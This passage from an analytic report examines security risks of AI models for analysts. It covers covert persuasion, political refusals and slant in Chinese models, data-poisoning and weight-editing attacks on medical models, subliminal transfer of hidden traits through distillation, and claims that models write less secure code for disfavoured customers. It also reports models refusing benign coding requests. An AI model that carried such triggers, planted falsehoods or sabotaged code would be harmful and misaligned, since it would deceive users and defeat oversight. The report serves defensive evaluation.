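A shift of this size would be hard to notice in one person, but it could matter in a team. If 25 analysts make independent errors, their average judgement varies a fifth as much as one person's (1/√25), or 0.2 standard deviations. If all 25 use the same slanted model and each shifts by 0.168 standard deviations, the team's average also shifts by 0.168. Adding analysts reduces the random error but not the shared shift.

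Timing could also favour the attacker. People who had an opening for a conversation about basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey showed a shift of 0.099, about three times the overall figure. Velez and colleagues caution against a causal reading, since these people's own behaviour put them in that group. But if covert effects fade within days, an analyst who writes an assessment straight after reading the model's summary would do so before the effect had faded much.

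Other differences probably make analysts harder to steer. Experimenters often choose subjects on which people have weak opinions, whereas an analyst knows the country, has to give sources and has a supervisor who may disagree. People also slightly notice covert persuasion. Users of the covertly persuasive chatbot rated it 0.13 standard deviations higher on "trying to persuade" than other participants rated theirs, and were somewhat less willing to keep using it, although they trusted it just as much. Over months, a few analysts with the same suspicion could discuss it with each other.

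Repeated use may strengthen or weaken an AI's influence. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged 300 times whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy. After each judgement they saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They did so in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed, and working with it increased their own bias. However, judging faces at a glance is very different from assessing a foreign ministry, and the eight weekly-use results suggest the opposite effect. None of these experiments tested intelligence or policy analysts, so any estimate of the effect on them is a guess based on people in quite different circumstances.

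### Refusals and stock phrases in released models

Most measurements of released models concern China, where the law openly requires political restrictions. Rules that took effect in August 2023 require developers to uphold "core socialist values" and to pass a security assessment before offering certain services to the public.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models. They took the questions from events censored on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports and from Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They aimed to ask each model each question in 100 separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. The American models refused between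 0 and 2.8 percent of the time.

Answers could also be completely wrong, meaning they lacked the key facts of a correct answer. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely wrong, compared with 6 to 10 percent of those from the American models tested. Some disputed the question, and others avoided the point, as when a model explained Chinese internet policy without mentioning that the government blocks foreign websites. A few contained invented facts, including one that described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

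The gap narrowed sharply on 30 less sensitive questions, so less advanced technology doesn't explain all of it. The language of the question doesn't either, since it made less difference than the country where the developer was based. Of the four Chinese models, ChatGLM refused least and was the only one released before the rules took effect. Pan and Xu find this suggestive but stress that their comparison cannot prove that regulation caused the refusals. Three of the four Chinese models also date from 2023, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current models.

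The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested three DeepSeek models in 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that they repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The absolute rates were low. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives figures for one of the three, DeepSeek V3.1, which matched such narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models. CAISI has a stake in the results because it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary used them to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". However, Pan and Xu's academic work also finds a gap in the same direction.

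Results for another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, depended much more on the language of the questions. CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26 percent of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. These scores come from a larger set of questions, so they aren't directly comparable with the earlier DeepSeek figures. CAISI's later reports don't cover this subject. Its report on DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026) covers capability and cost, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking.

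*Controlling information in the age of AI* reports a different pattern, based on over 100 prompts to three Chinese chatbots. Questions in English, French and Japanese drew almost the same refusals and official phrases as questions in Mandarin. The choice of models and questions may explain the difference. A public chatbot can also have extra filters on the company's servers, which a downloaded model does not include.

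An agency with its own copy of a model needs to know how much of the slant is in the parameters, and some of it evidently is. TechRepublic notes that the censorship in DeepSeek's models appears even when they run locally. *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, found that developers who built products on Chinese models struggled to remove the official line from them.

### From censorship to covert persuasion

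Most of this behaviour is easy to recognise. According to the China Media Project (2025), one DeepSeek model answered sensitive questions with template responses like those in state media. StopFake describes an Estonian report in which DeepSeek, asked about the atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha, added, unprompted, that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue." An analyst would recognise that as the Chinese government's position. The list of sensitive subjects is also largely public knowledge, so an agency can look elsewhere for information on Taiwan or Tiananmen.

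Covert persuasion would require a slant that readers do not recognise, on a question where they have no reason to expect one. Some of the measured behaviour comes closer to this, such as an answer on internet policy that omits the blocking of websites but reads like an ordinary answer. Pan and Xu expect such gaps to matter most to people who know little about the subject, since informed users learn little from the model. The slant can also appear outside questions about Chinese politics. CEIAS, a research institute that studies Asia, examines how Chinese political alignment affects answers about other countries. DeepSeek also refused Pan and Xu's request for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong.

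Nobody appears to have shown that a released model shifts its users' views by design. That would require showing that the model is slanted as released, that using it changes people's views, and that the developer intended this. Pan and Xu, like CAISI, measured models' answers but not their effect on readers. Velez and colleagues did measure the effect on readers, but they wrote the hidden instruction themselves. The agency's own staff write its model's instructions, so an outsider would need an accomplice or a doctored chat template to add a hidden one. A slant in the parameters would leave no written instruction to find. Researchers have trained test models to favour a politician, but those models were never products.

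The chatbot Grok is the best-known case of a released product that pushed a political claim. According to Velez and colleagues, in May 2025 it began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The insertions were too obvious to count as covert, and no one measured what users came to believe.

Intent is hard to establish because a government can influence a model without the developer's help. Fortune (2026) reports on a study in *Nature* in which researchers gave a model extra training on text scripted by the Chinese state. The model had called China an autocracy, but after 64,000 examples it described China as democratic and used the party's term, "people's democracy". State media publish large amounts of such text on the open web, where any developer may collect it.

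The researchers could not repeat this experiment on closed American models, so they compared those models' answers in Chinese and English. Claude Sonnet's Chinese answer was more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions than its English answer 68.8 percent of the time. An agency that avoids Chinese models may therefore still get slanted answers when its analysts work in Chinese, as specialists on China often do. Analysts can ask the same question in English and compare the two answers, but this would not reveal a slant that appears in both languages.

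## Experiments with corrupted facts and with outputs reused as training data

A false figure is harder to notice than a slanted summary. An analyst who distrusts a summary can look for the other side of the argument. But suppose the analyst asks how many power transformers a foreign supplier can build in a year, and the model answers 400 when the true number is 150. The answer contains no opinion that might make the analyst suspicious, and every estimate that uses the figure will be wrong.

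### False medical facts in the training data

Medicine is a good field for studying corrupted facts because experts have already written down many of the right answers. Alber, Yang and Alyakin (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated an outsider who plants false articles on the web before a developer collects its training text. They used AI to write the articles, mixed them into the Pile, a popular public collection of training text, and trained their own models on the result. NYU Langone, the team's hospital, gives the example of a made-up study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia. An attacker could hide such articles in parts of a web page that visitors never see but an automated collector copies.

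In one attack, false text replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 percent. The 2,000 articles this took cost $5 to generate, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful answers rose by 4.8 percent. For vaccine misinformation, Kowatek's *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs* relays the finding that more than 7 percent of answers were harmful when 0.001 percent of training tokens were false, and more than 10 percent when 0.01 percent were.

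Alber and colleagues estimated that the same attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles and less than $100. The estimate assumes the attacker must keep the share of false text constant. If the number of documents matters more than the share, as it does for simple backdoors, the attacker may need far fewer articles.

The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard benchmarks. This may be partly because few benchmark questions concern the poisoned subject. If 10 of 1,000 questions do, a model that gets all ten wrong loses only one percentage point. But Kowatek also reports that in a larger attack, the models got worse on medical topics the researchers had not targeted. Picking an answer from a list is probably also easier than writing sound advice, so a benchmark can miss errors that appear in free text.

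Alber and colleagues had more success checking the model's answers. They compared its medical statements with a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts such as which drug treats which disease. The check, which can run on an ordinary computer, caught 91.9 percent of harmful content. Its F1 score, which combines that share with the share of flags that are correct, was 85.7 percent, which implies that about one flag in five was false.

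A larger share of the flags would be false where harmful answers are rarer than in the test. If half of the tested answers were harmful, the check wrongly flagged about 23 percent of the harmless ones. In a hospital where 7 of every 100 answers were harmful, it would correctly flag about 6 of them and wrongly flag about 21 harmless ones. A doctor could still accept that, since looking up 27 answers is less work than looking up 100.

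### A figure that an analyst relies on

A hostile developer, or someone who uploads an altered copy of a model, can change the model directly instead of planting false articles and hoping they end up in its training data. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, inserted chosen medical falsehoods by changing 1.1 percent of a model's weights. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* recounts how the makers of PoisonGPT edited an open model to spread misinformation about chosen subjects, then put it on Hugging Face to show that people might download it without knowing it had been altered. Fine-tuning can also change a model's recommendations. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* describes attacks that make a model discourage vaccination,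 suggest harmful drug combinations or recommend unnecessary scans.

Targeted edits suit an attacker who wants one particular figure to be wrong. Random testing is very unlikely to find such an edit, since a tester who checks 1,000 facts out of a million has only a one in a thousand chance of including the altered one. Repeating a question doesn't help, because the model may give the same false answer every time. An analyst using the model has a much easier task, because they need to check only the few figures their assessment depends on.

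For some of these, the agency can copy the medical method by carrying a database of material strengths, chemical constants or registered ships across the air gap and looking figures up automatically. But nobody keeps a reliable public database of what a factory will produce next year or how much fuel a foreign ministry of defence has stored. For such figures, the analyst has to go back to a document that the model did not write or summarise, such as the supplier's annual report.

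As with code, a second model from an unrelated developer is a good check on what the first developer planted, but a poor one on false articles that an outsider spread across the web, since both developers may have collected them. Similarly, if a colleague copied the model's figure of 400 transformers into the agency's database last year, an analyst who finds it there will think that two sources agree. Staff can prevent this by recording each figure's source and marking those that only the model supplied.

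### Preferences that pass through numbers

The agency might also use the model's answers to train another model. Developers often do this, and call it distillation, because it is a cheap way to train a smaller model from a larger one. The second model could learn the first one's false facts and insecure code. Careful reviewers could remove those from the training data, but Cloud, Le and colleagues found that a model can also pass on a trait through text unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning. They published their first results in 2025 and a version in *Nature* in April 2026.

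*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. A model called the teacher receives a hidden instruction saying that it loves a certain animal and thinks about it all the time. The researchers ask it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a student, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining sequences. Finally, they ask the student to name its favourite animal.

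In the best-known experiment, the student model named owls over 60 percent of the time, up from about 12 percent, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. Cloud and colleagues saw similar effects when the teacher model wrote code or simple mathematical reasoning. Nature Asia reports that when the teacher gave harmful answers, its students did too, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

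Stricter filtering would not have helped, because the data contained nothing recognisable to remove. Cloud and colleagues asked other AI models to identify the trait from the data, and also showed a model many examples at once in its prompt. According to Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, neither method worked. The trait passed from teacher to student mainly when both were the same model, such as two copies of GPT-4.1.

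### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues explained this condition with a theorem about training. Let θ₀ be the parameters that teacher and student share at the start. The teacher then becomes θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is a small change that makes it more likely to name owls. Take any prompt, such as a request for numbers, and let J be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each parameter changes. To a first approximation, the teacher's outputs on that prompt differ from the student's by JΔ. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by

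δ = ηJᵀJΔ.

The overlap between this movement and the teacher's is

Δ · δ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about. If Δ was a training step that raised the probability of "owl", the student's step raises it too or leaves it unchanged. When the two models start from different parameters, each has its own matrix, so the overlap is no longer a squared length and can be positive or negative.

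The theorem covers only one small step and doesn't predict how large the effect will be. It also assumes that the teacher's parameters changed, but in many of the experiments only its instructions changed. Later research helps close this second gap. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that such an instruction works much like adding a fixed list of numbers to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns to add a similar list.

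Lecture notes from MIT, Syla and Li (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, give a second explanation that does not need a shared start. It rests on the observation that the probability of a response r to a prompt p under an instruction s roughly follows

log Pr(r | p, s) ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r),

where φ and ψ are lists of about 10,000 numbers. The owl instruction moves φ in a certain direction. Number sequences written under that instruction tend to point slightly the same way, and training adds them up. Suppose the owl-related part of each example is only a fiftieth as large as its random part. Over 10,000 examples, the consistent parts add up to 200 units, while the random parts partly cancel and leave about 100. A reviewer who reads the examples one at a time would see only noise.

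If ψ is similar in different models, as Syla and Li assume, an attacker doesn't need a teacher to write the training examples. The attacker can take an ordinary set of examples written by other people and keep only those that point in the desired direction.

### How robust the effect is

Later experiments gave conflicting results about how easily subliminal learning happens. Nief and colleagues found it fragile. In one test, a student named wolves 50.4 percent of the time when its opening instruction was the same as in training, but only 12.9 percent when there was no opening instruction, close to the original model's 8.9 percent. The effect also vanished when they updated all of the student's parameters instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small add-on.

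Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, then showed that updating all the parameters does transmit the trait if the researcher adjusts the size of the training steps and uses far more data. Feng used up to a million examples, compared with the 10,000 that Nief and colleagues had used. An agency that sends its model 100,000 requests a day would collect a million answers in ten days.

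Results for the same model can also conflict. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe found that student models based on the 8-billion-parameter version named the teacher's animal almost every time. One laboratory's failure to transmit a trait is therefore poor evidence that transmission cannot happen under slightly different settings.

A student model may pick up a subject from its teacher's outputs more readily than the teacher's opinion of it. Amjith and colleagues trained students on numbers generated by a teacher that expressed love for cats and by one that expressed hatred of them. When asked which animal they loved, students of the first teacher named a cat in 42 percent of answers and students of the second in 39 percent, compared with 8 percent for the original model. The attitude did transfer for the colour crimson. Students of the teacher that expressed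 love for it named it as their favourite in 65 percent of answers, compared with 3 percent for students of the teacher that expressed hatred of it. An attacker who wanted a second model to favour a certain supplier might succeed only in making it mention that supplier more often.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether the shared start is necessary. They used small models that differed in their starting parameters, in the order of their training text, or in both. Other researchers had trained most of these models, but Tang and colleagues trained those that differed only in their starting parameters. They counted a student as a success only if it was more likely than every comparison student trained on unbiased numbers to name the teacher's animal.

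| Teacher and student | Successful students | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting parameters, different order of text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting parameters, same order of text | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect therefore doesn't require a shared start, but it is far weaker without one. Most of these models had only 160 million parameters, and the largest gains between different models often came after so much training that the students' general language ability had suffered.

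Using unrelated models as teacher and student no longer protected against the transfer of traits when Tang and colleagues changed the training method. The student wrote ordinary text and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Traits passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and among the smaller models, a shared starting point did not consistently help transfer. The student learned the teacher's preference from the probabilities, so the text itself did not need to contain any sign of it.

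Prose may also transmit more than numbers do. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025) reports that normal-looking text passed favourable views of subjects such as the United Kingdom, Stalin and Ronald Reagan between different model families, though only under some conditions. But most of these experiments concern favourite animals and similar tastes, and Nature Asia notes that nobody yet knows how more complex traits would pass between models.

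### Training a second model on the first one's answers

Suppose the agency downloads a modified version of a well-known open model and later learns that nobody can vouch for whoever modified it. The agency switches to the original developer's version and, to keep the house style its staff are used to, fine-tunes it on a year of the old model's saved answers. Subliminal learning is strongest when two models have the same starting parameters, as these do. The fine-tuning could therefore restore part of what the agency was trying to remove, even if reviewers had read every saved answer and found nothing wrong.

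Choosing a replacement from an unrelated developer would make this much less likely, as long as the agency trained it on the text of the answers and not on the suspect model's probabilities. Any model could still learn ordinary errors from the saved answers, such as the claim that the supplier can build 400 transformers a year. If the answers contain insecure code, training on them could also make the replacement misbehave more broadly, as GPT-4o did after fine-tuning on such code. The safest course is to train on text that people wrote or checked and leave out the suspect model's answers.

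Rewriting the answers is a less certain remedy. Hadley and Gultepe cite earlier experiments in which paraphrasing the data or shuffling its numbers destroyed the hidden signal. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers that had the same frequencies, 40 to 92 percent of the effect remained in some small models. Paraphrasing would also leave any false figures in the data.

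An agency that has to reuse the answers can first inspect them with the model's help, because it has the model's files. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes a method of searching for the instruction that would make a model most likely to produce a given dataset. The method recovered an instruction naming the hidden animal in 18 of 20 runs, while seven standard techniques never did. It also worked on some datasets that did not change the student. In these tests, a single instruction had shaped the whole dataset, so a year of answers from a model with a rarely triggered fault could be much harder to interpret.

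After training, the agency can examine the second model. Amjith and colleagues translated the changes in a student's parameters into words and identified the trait of nearly every student, without seeing the training data. Asking the student questions is less reliable. In one of Feng's runs, the probability of "cat" rose steadily for a thousand training steps before the word appeared in sampled answers. The tester may also ask about the wrong thing, since *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student sometimes picks up a related trait more strongly than the teacher's own trait. An agency worried about one supplier would also have to ask about that supplier's competitors and home country.

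## Released models whose code security changes with the named customer

Testers who didn't train a model themselves have to guess what might trigger a backdoor in it, and the customer's name is an obvious guess. Between November 2025 and October 2026, three companies published tests of this guess on models released by Chinese developers. Each company gave a model the same programming tasks repeatedly, changed the description of the customer, and compared how secure the code was. All three reported less secure code for certain customers that the Chinese government opposes or sees as rivals.

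All three companies also stand to gain from concern about the problem. CrowdStrike sells security software. Booz Allen Hamilton, a US government contractor, sells evaluations of AI models. Hirundo repairs models for organisations that run them, and it released a repaired model with its results.

### DeepSeek-R1 and a customer in Tibet

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes tests of R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike tested the model without any filters that DeepSeek's app might add, so the results should also apply to a copy on a closed network.

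The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas, such as databases and cryptography. Every prompt began by telling the model that it was a code-generating assistant, and the researchers completed that sentence in 121 ways, for example "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". None of these endings was relevant to the task. The researchers sent each combination of task and wording five times, for 250 responses per wording and 30,250 in all. A second language model graded the security of each response from 1 to 5. To check these grades, a person graded 85 of the responses, and the grading model identified vulnerable code with 91 percent accuracy.

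R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time when no customer was named and 27.2 percent of the time when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a relative increase of 43 percent, or 8.2 percentage points, though CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50 percent. CrowdStrike also says that mentioning Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, or the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, led to significantly less secure code, but it gives no rates for either.

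The Tibet wording changed both the type of customer and the place, so the extra flaws could come partly from the mention of industrial control. CrowdStrike's list of wordings appears to include an industrial control system with no place named, but the company publishes no rate for that wording. It also publishes no figures for how the two Western models in its comparison responded to the same wordings.

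The grading model's 9 percent error rate is about as large as the gap it measured. If errors are equally common for every customer, the measured gap is smaller than the real one. Errors could create a false gap only if the model graded some customers' code differently, perhaps because a comment in the code contained the word "Tibet".

In a follow-up test, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete web app for a Uyghur community. The app had a sign-up form, a database and a panel for managing accounts, but nothing checked whether a visitor had logged in, so anyone could open the panel. Severe flaws appeared every time the researchers repeated the request. Apps for a football fan club had much milder flaws. CrowdStrike doesn't say how many times it repeated the request, so this comparison serves mainly as an example.

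R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, while the Western models almost always wrote it. R1's written reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the program, but its answer was a one-line apology. No outside filter was in place, so this behaviour must come from the model's parameters.

CrowdStrike saw the same patterns, often more strongly, in a smaller model that DeepSeek made by training a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on R1's answers. That would fit the experiments in which traits passed from one model to another through training data. But CrowdStrike doesn't report how the Llama model behaved before this training, so it may already have shown some of these patterns.

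### Five models and a US government label

Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compared four Chinese models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in May 2026, measuring how a "vulnerability score" changed when the instructions said that the code was for the US government. The score rose by 130 percent for Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, 20 percent for MiniMax M2.5 and 5 percent for DeepSeek V4-Pro. It did not change for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and it fell by 18 percent for Claude. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* notes that Kimi also had the lowest score of the five overall. This fits poorly with Booz Allen's statement that Chinese models write less secure code in general.

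The 130 percent figure is hard to interpret because it describes a change in a score that combines the findings of code scanners, pattern searches and a language model's review. A rise from 1 to 2.3 would be 130 percent, and so would a rise from 0.1 to 0.23. Booz Allen doesn't publish the share of programs with a serious flaw under each label, which would allow a comparison with CrowdStrike's result.

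The number of programs behind the figure is also unknown. Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* mentions more than 2,800 trials, but its technical appendix gives 3,389 and says that refusals left only 1,016 to score for vulnerabilities. Refusals cannot explain all of the unscored runs, which were 70 percent of the total, because the five models refused an average of 35 percent of the time even on the politically sensitive tasks. Many of the other unscored runs probably produced no new program, since some tasks asked a model to audit existing code.

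If the 1,016 programs were spread evenly over five models and 27 customer labels, there would be seven or eight for each model and label. The main comparison probably uses more, because Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times. Four of the eight tasks asked for a complete new program, so 15 attempts at each would produce 60 programs per model and label. Even with 60, a few bad programs could change the score a lot.

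#### Which instructions the models received

Booz Allen described the customer with either a short label or a persona several sentences long. The labels, such as "for a United States federal agency", contained no advice about security. The American persona worked for a defence contractor, had to meet named government security standards and took pride in "hardened, production-grade code". The neutral persona was simply a senior software engineer.

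The headline chart seems to use the short label, because its caption and example prompt mention a government agency and no security standards, but its title includes the word "persona". If the figures came from the long American persona, Qwen3-Coder's result would be more alarming, since the model would have written worse code after being asked for better code. Claude's improvement would be unremarkable, because it had received security instructions that the neutral version lacked.

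The labels also include a Chinese central government agency. Results for that label could show whether Qwen3-Coder reacts to the United States specifically or to any government, but Booz Allen has not published them.

#### Local copies or an online service

The main report lists online access and local hosting among the conditions varied in the tests. A Booz Allen representative told Fox News that the team used the Chinese models online and did not download them. The appendix also refers to reasoning that the vendors' online services returned.

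The difference matters to an organisation that runs its own copy, because that copy would not include any hidden instructions or filters that the vendor adds online. Lennart Heim, an independent AI researcher, told Fox News that Chinese models may be more prone to bias when people use them online. In one example in the appendix, MiniMax's reasoning cited a ban on military work "according to my instructions". Booz Allen takes this to be a rule from the model's training, but the phrase could equally refer to a hidden instruction.

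#### The refusal figures

Booz Allen also asked the models to build tools for US agencies on subjects sensitive in China, and paired most of these requests with a matching one about Russia. According to the appendix, every Chinese model accepted the Russian version and refused the Chinese one "in all cases". But its chart contradicts this, showing average refusal rates of 80 percent for MiniMax, 54 percent for Qwen3-Coder, 32 percent for Kimi and 8 percent for DeepSeek, against 2 percent for Claude. The appendix also says the pattern held for all five vendors, although only four are Chinese. The chart still supports the weaker claim that the Chinese models refused such requests more often than Claude did, but the contradiction lowers confidence in the vulnerability figures, which come from the same data and which outsiders can't recalculate.

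### Attacks on running apps

The third study, *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026), used a stricter measure. The company Hirundo ran a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder itself and asked it thousands of times for the same web service, in which users register, log in and store a private text. The task comes from BaxBench, the benchmark that attacks finished apps. An app counted as exploitable if at least one of the benchmark's ready-made attacks succeeded, so the result did not depend on a grader's opinion.

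Hirundo collected 190 apps for each customer. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that 70 percent of the apps for a US defence contractor were exploitable, compared with 59 percent of those for a Chinese one. Nearly half of the apps for a Hong Kong democracy group let any logged-in user read everyone's private texts, compared with about a third of those for a neutral customer.

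Asking for secure code did not help. In a smaller test with a security instruction in the prompt, 74 percent of the apps for the US contractor were exploitable, compared with 59 percent of those for a neutral customer.

Hirundo tried 11 tasks on a small scale and picked the one with the clearest gap, and it chose the American and Hong Kong customers as extreme cases. If all 190 apps per customer were generated after the task was picked, the comparison is a fair test of this one task. If some were generated before, the gap is probably too large, because the figures still include the luck that made this task stand out. Either way, the result is little evidence about the other ten tasks.

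Counting apps that only partly worked also makes the results harder to interpret. BaxBench's public ranking includes only apps that pass all of its functional tests. Hirundo included every app in which users could sign up and log in, since the stricter rule would have excluded most of what this small model writes. But an attack can fail simply because the feature it targets is broken. If the model happened to write more complete apps for the American contractor, more attacks would succeed even if the code were written just as carefully.

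Hirundo then gave the model further training meant to remove its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. None of the three gaps was statistically significant in the modified model. Luria concludes that the weakness is in the parameters and that the company has fixed it. The further training was hardly needed to establish the first conclusion, because Hirundo had run the original model itself and changed only the prompt, so the difference had to come from how the parameters responded to the prompt.

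Several things weaken the experiment as evidence that political training caused the gap. A gap can lose statistical significance without disappearing. Even if the gap between the two contractors had fallen from 11 points to exactly zero, a change that large between two sets of 380 apps would arise by chance about 11 percent of the time. Three gaps shrinking together is better evidence, but gaps chosen for being large tend to shrink when measured again, so a fresh run of the unmodified model would be a useful control. The modified model also kept one significant gap, between the US contractor and the neutral customer. Hirundo interprets this to mean that the model now reacts to the type of organisation and no longer to the country.

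For someone deciding whether to use this model, the difference between customers may matter less than the baseline failure rate. Uren (2026) notes in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* that even the Chinese contractor's apps failed more than half the time, so anyone using the model's code needs other checks, whoever the customer is.

### How much of the gap could be chance

Two groups of programs will rarely have exactly the same share of flaws, even if the wording makes no difference. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as wide as the one observed. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The published rates are enough to calculate the p-value for three of the comparisons.

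| Comparison | Rates of flawed programs | Programs in each group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1: control system in Tibet, no customer (CrowdStrike) | 27.2% and 19% | 250 and 250 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-Coder: US contractor, Chinese contractor (Luria) | 70% and 59% | 190 and 190 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-Coder with a security instruction: US contractor, neutral customer (Luria) | 74% and 59% | 70 and 140 | 0.03 |

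Each result would be significant at the usual 0.05 threshold if it were the only comparison. But CrowdStrike could compare 120 wordings with the plain prompt, and about six would produce a p-value below 0.05 even if none had any effect. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives about 0.0004. The Tibet result is far from meeting that standard. If all the wordings had a true rate of 19 percent, the highest measured rate would probably reach about 25 percent by luck, not far below 27.2 percent.

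Hirundo reports three gaps, so the same correction would set its threshold at about 0.017. Neither of its gaps in the table meets it.

Six of the eight places and groups on CrowdStrike's list are sensitive subjects in China, all except the United States and the Islamic State. Three names drawn at random from the list would all be sensitive 36 percent of the time. The fact that the three triggers CrowdStrike names (Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong) are all sensitive therefore adds little to its case.

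Pooling the wordings would give a much better test. The total of 121 fits a grid of 12 general descriptions of a customer, each combined with eight places or groups or with none, plus 13 named organisations. If the prompts were built that way, CrowdStrike has 3,000 responses (12 × 250) to prompts that mention Tibet and 3,000 to prompts that mention no place or group. Comparing the two sets would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise of less than four percentage points, even after correction for eight such comparisons. It would also separate the effect of mentioning Tibet from that of mentioning industrial control. CrowdStrike may have done something like this, since it reports significant effects for several triggers, but it publishes neither the pooled rates nor the test it used.

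Checking a single wording takes more responses than CrowdStrike collected. An 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 19 to 27.2 percent requires about 410 responses for each version of the prompt, or about 1,000 with the correction for 120 comparisons. Detecting Hirundo's 11-point gap would take about 300 apps per customer. An exact repeat of either study would have only about a 60 percent chance of a significant result even if the reported gap were correct, so one failed repeat would not refute either company's finding.

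These calculations treat each response as separate evidence about the model. CrowdStrike's 250 responses are five attempts at each of 50 tasks, while Hirundo's 190 apps are all attempts at the same task. CrowdStrike's result therefore applies more broadly to programming, while Hirundo's is better evidence about whether an attack would work.

### Tests by other researchers

No independent group appears to have repeated any of the three studies. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* found no outside replication of Hirundo's results by 1 November 2026, and no response from the Qwen team. The later studies do not replicate the earlier ones either, because each tested different models with a different measure. For example, Booz Allen's small figure for DeepSeek V4-Pro neither confirms nor contradicts CrowdStrike's result for the older R1.

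The closest independent test, *SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026), found no significant difference in how often code scanners flagged programs from neutral prompts and from prompts with details of any of eight sectors, such as defence, government or nuclear power. It gave nine programming tasks to seven models, for a total of 5,355 runs. The models included DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 32B, a general model related to Qwen3-Coder. The scanners flagged 14 percent of the programs from neutral prompts, 12 percent of those for defence and 11.5 percent of those for government.

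This is weaker evidence against the companies' claims than it looks. The prompts varied the customer's industry, while those claims concern its country or politics. R1 returned code for only 43 percent of the prompts. Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran estimate that they could reliably detect a difference of about nine percentage points in a sector, but that figure applies to decreases. Starting from 14 percent, they could reliably detect only a rise of about 13 points or more, so they would probably have missed one like CrowdStrike's.

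The scanners also missed real flaws. They flagged nothing in six of the nine tasks, but the two researchers found real flaws in 24 of the 90 programs they read from those tasks. These missed flaws were no more common in the sector prompts than in the neutral ones, though the numbers are small.

A much larger study shows that comparisons between customers can easily mislead. In *Identity or Prompt Noise?*, Eren, Barron and colleagues (2026) ran 30.7 million programs from seven models, none of them Chinese, after giving each model an irrelevant identity, such as a nationality or an occupation. They measured whether the programs worked and how they were written, but not whether they were secure. At first, country seemed to matter most, because it produced the widest spread in how the code was written in 12 of 14 combinations of model and benchmark.

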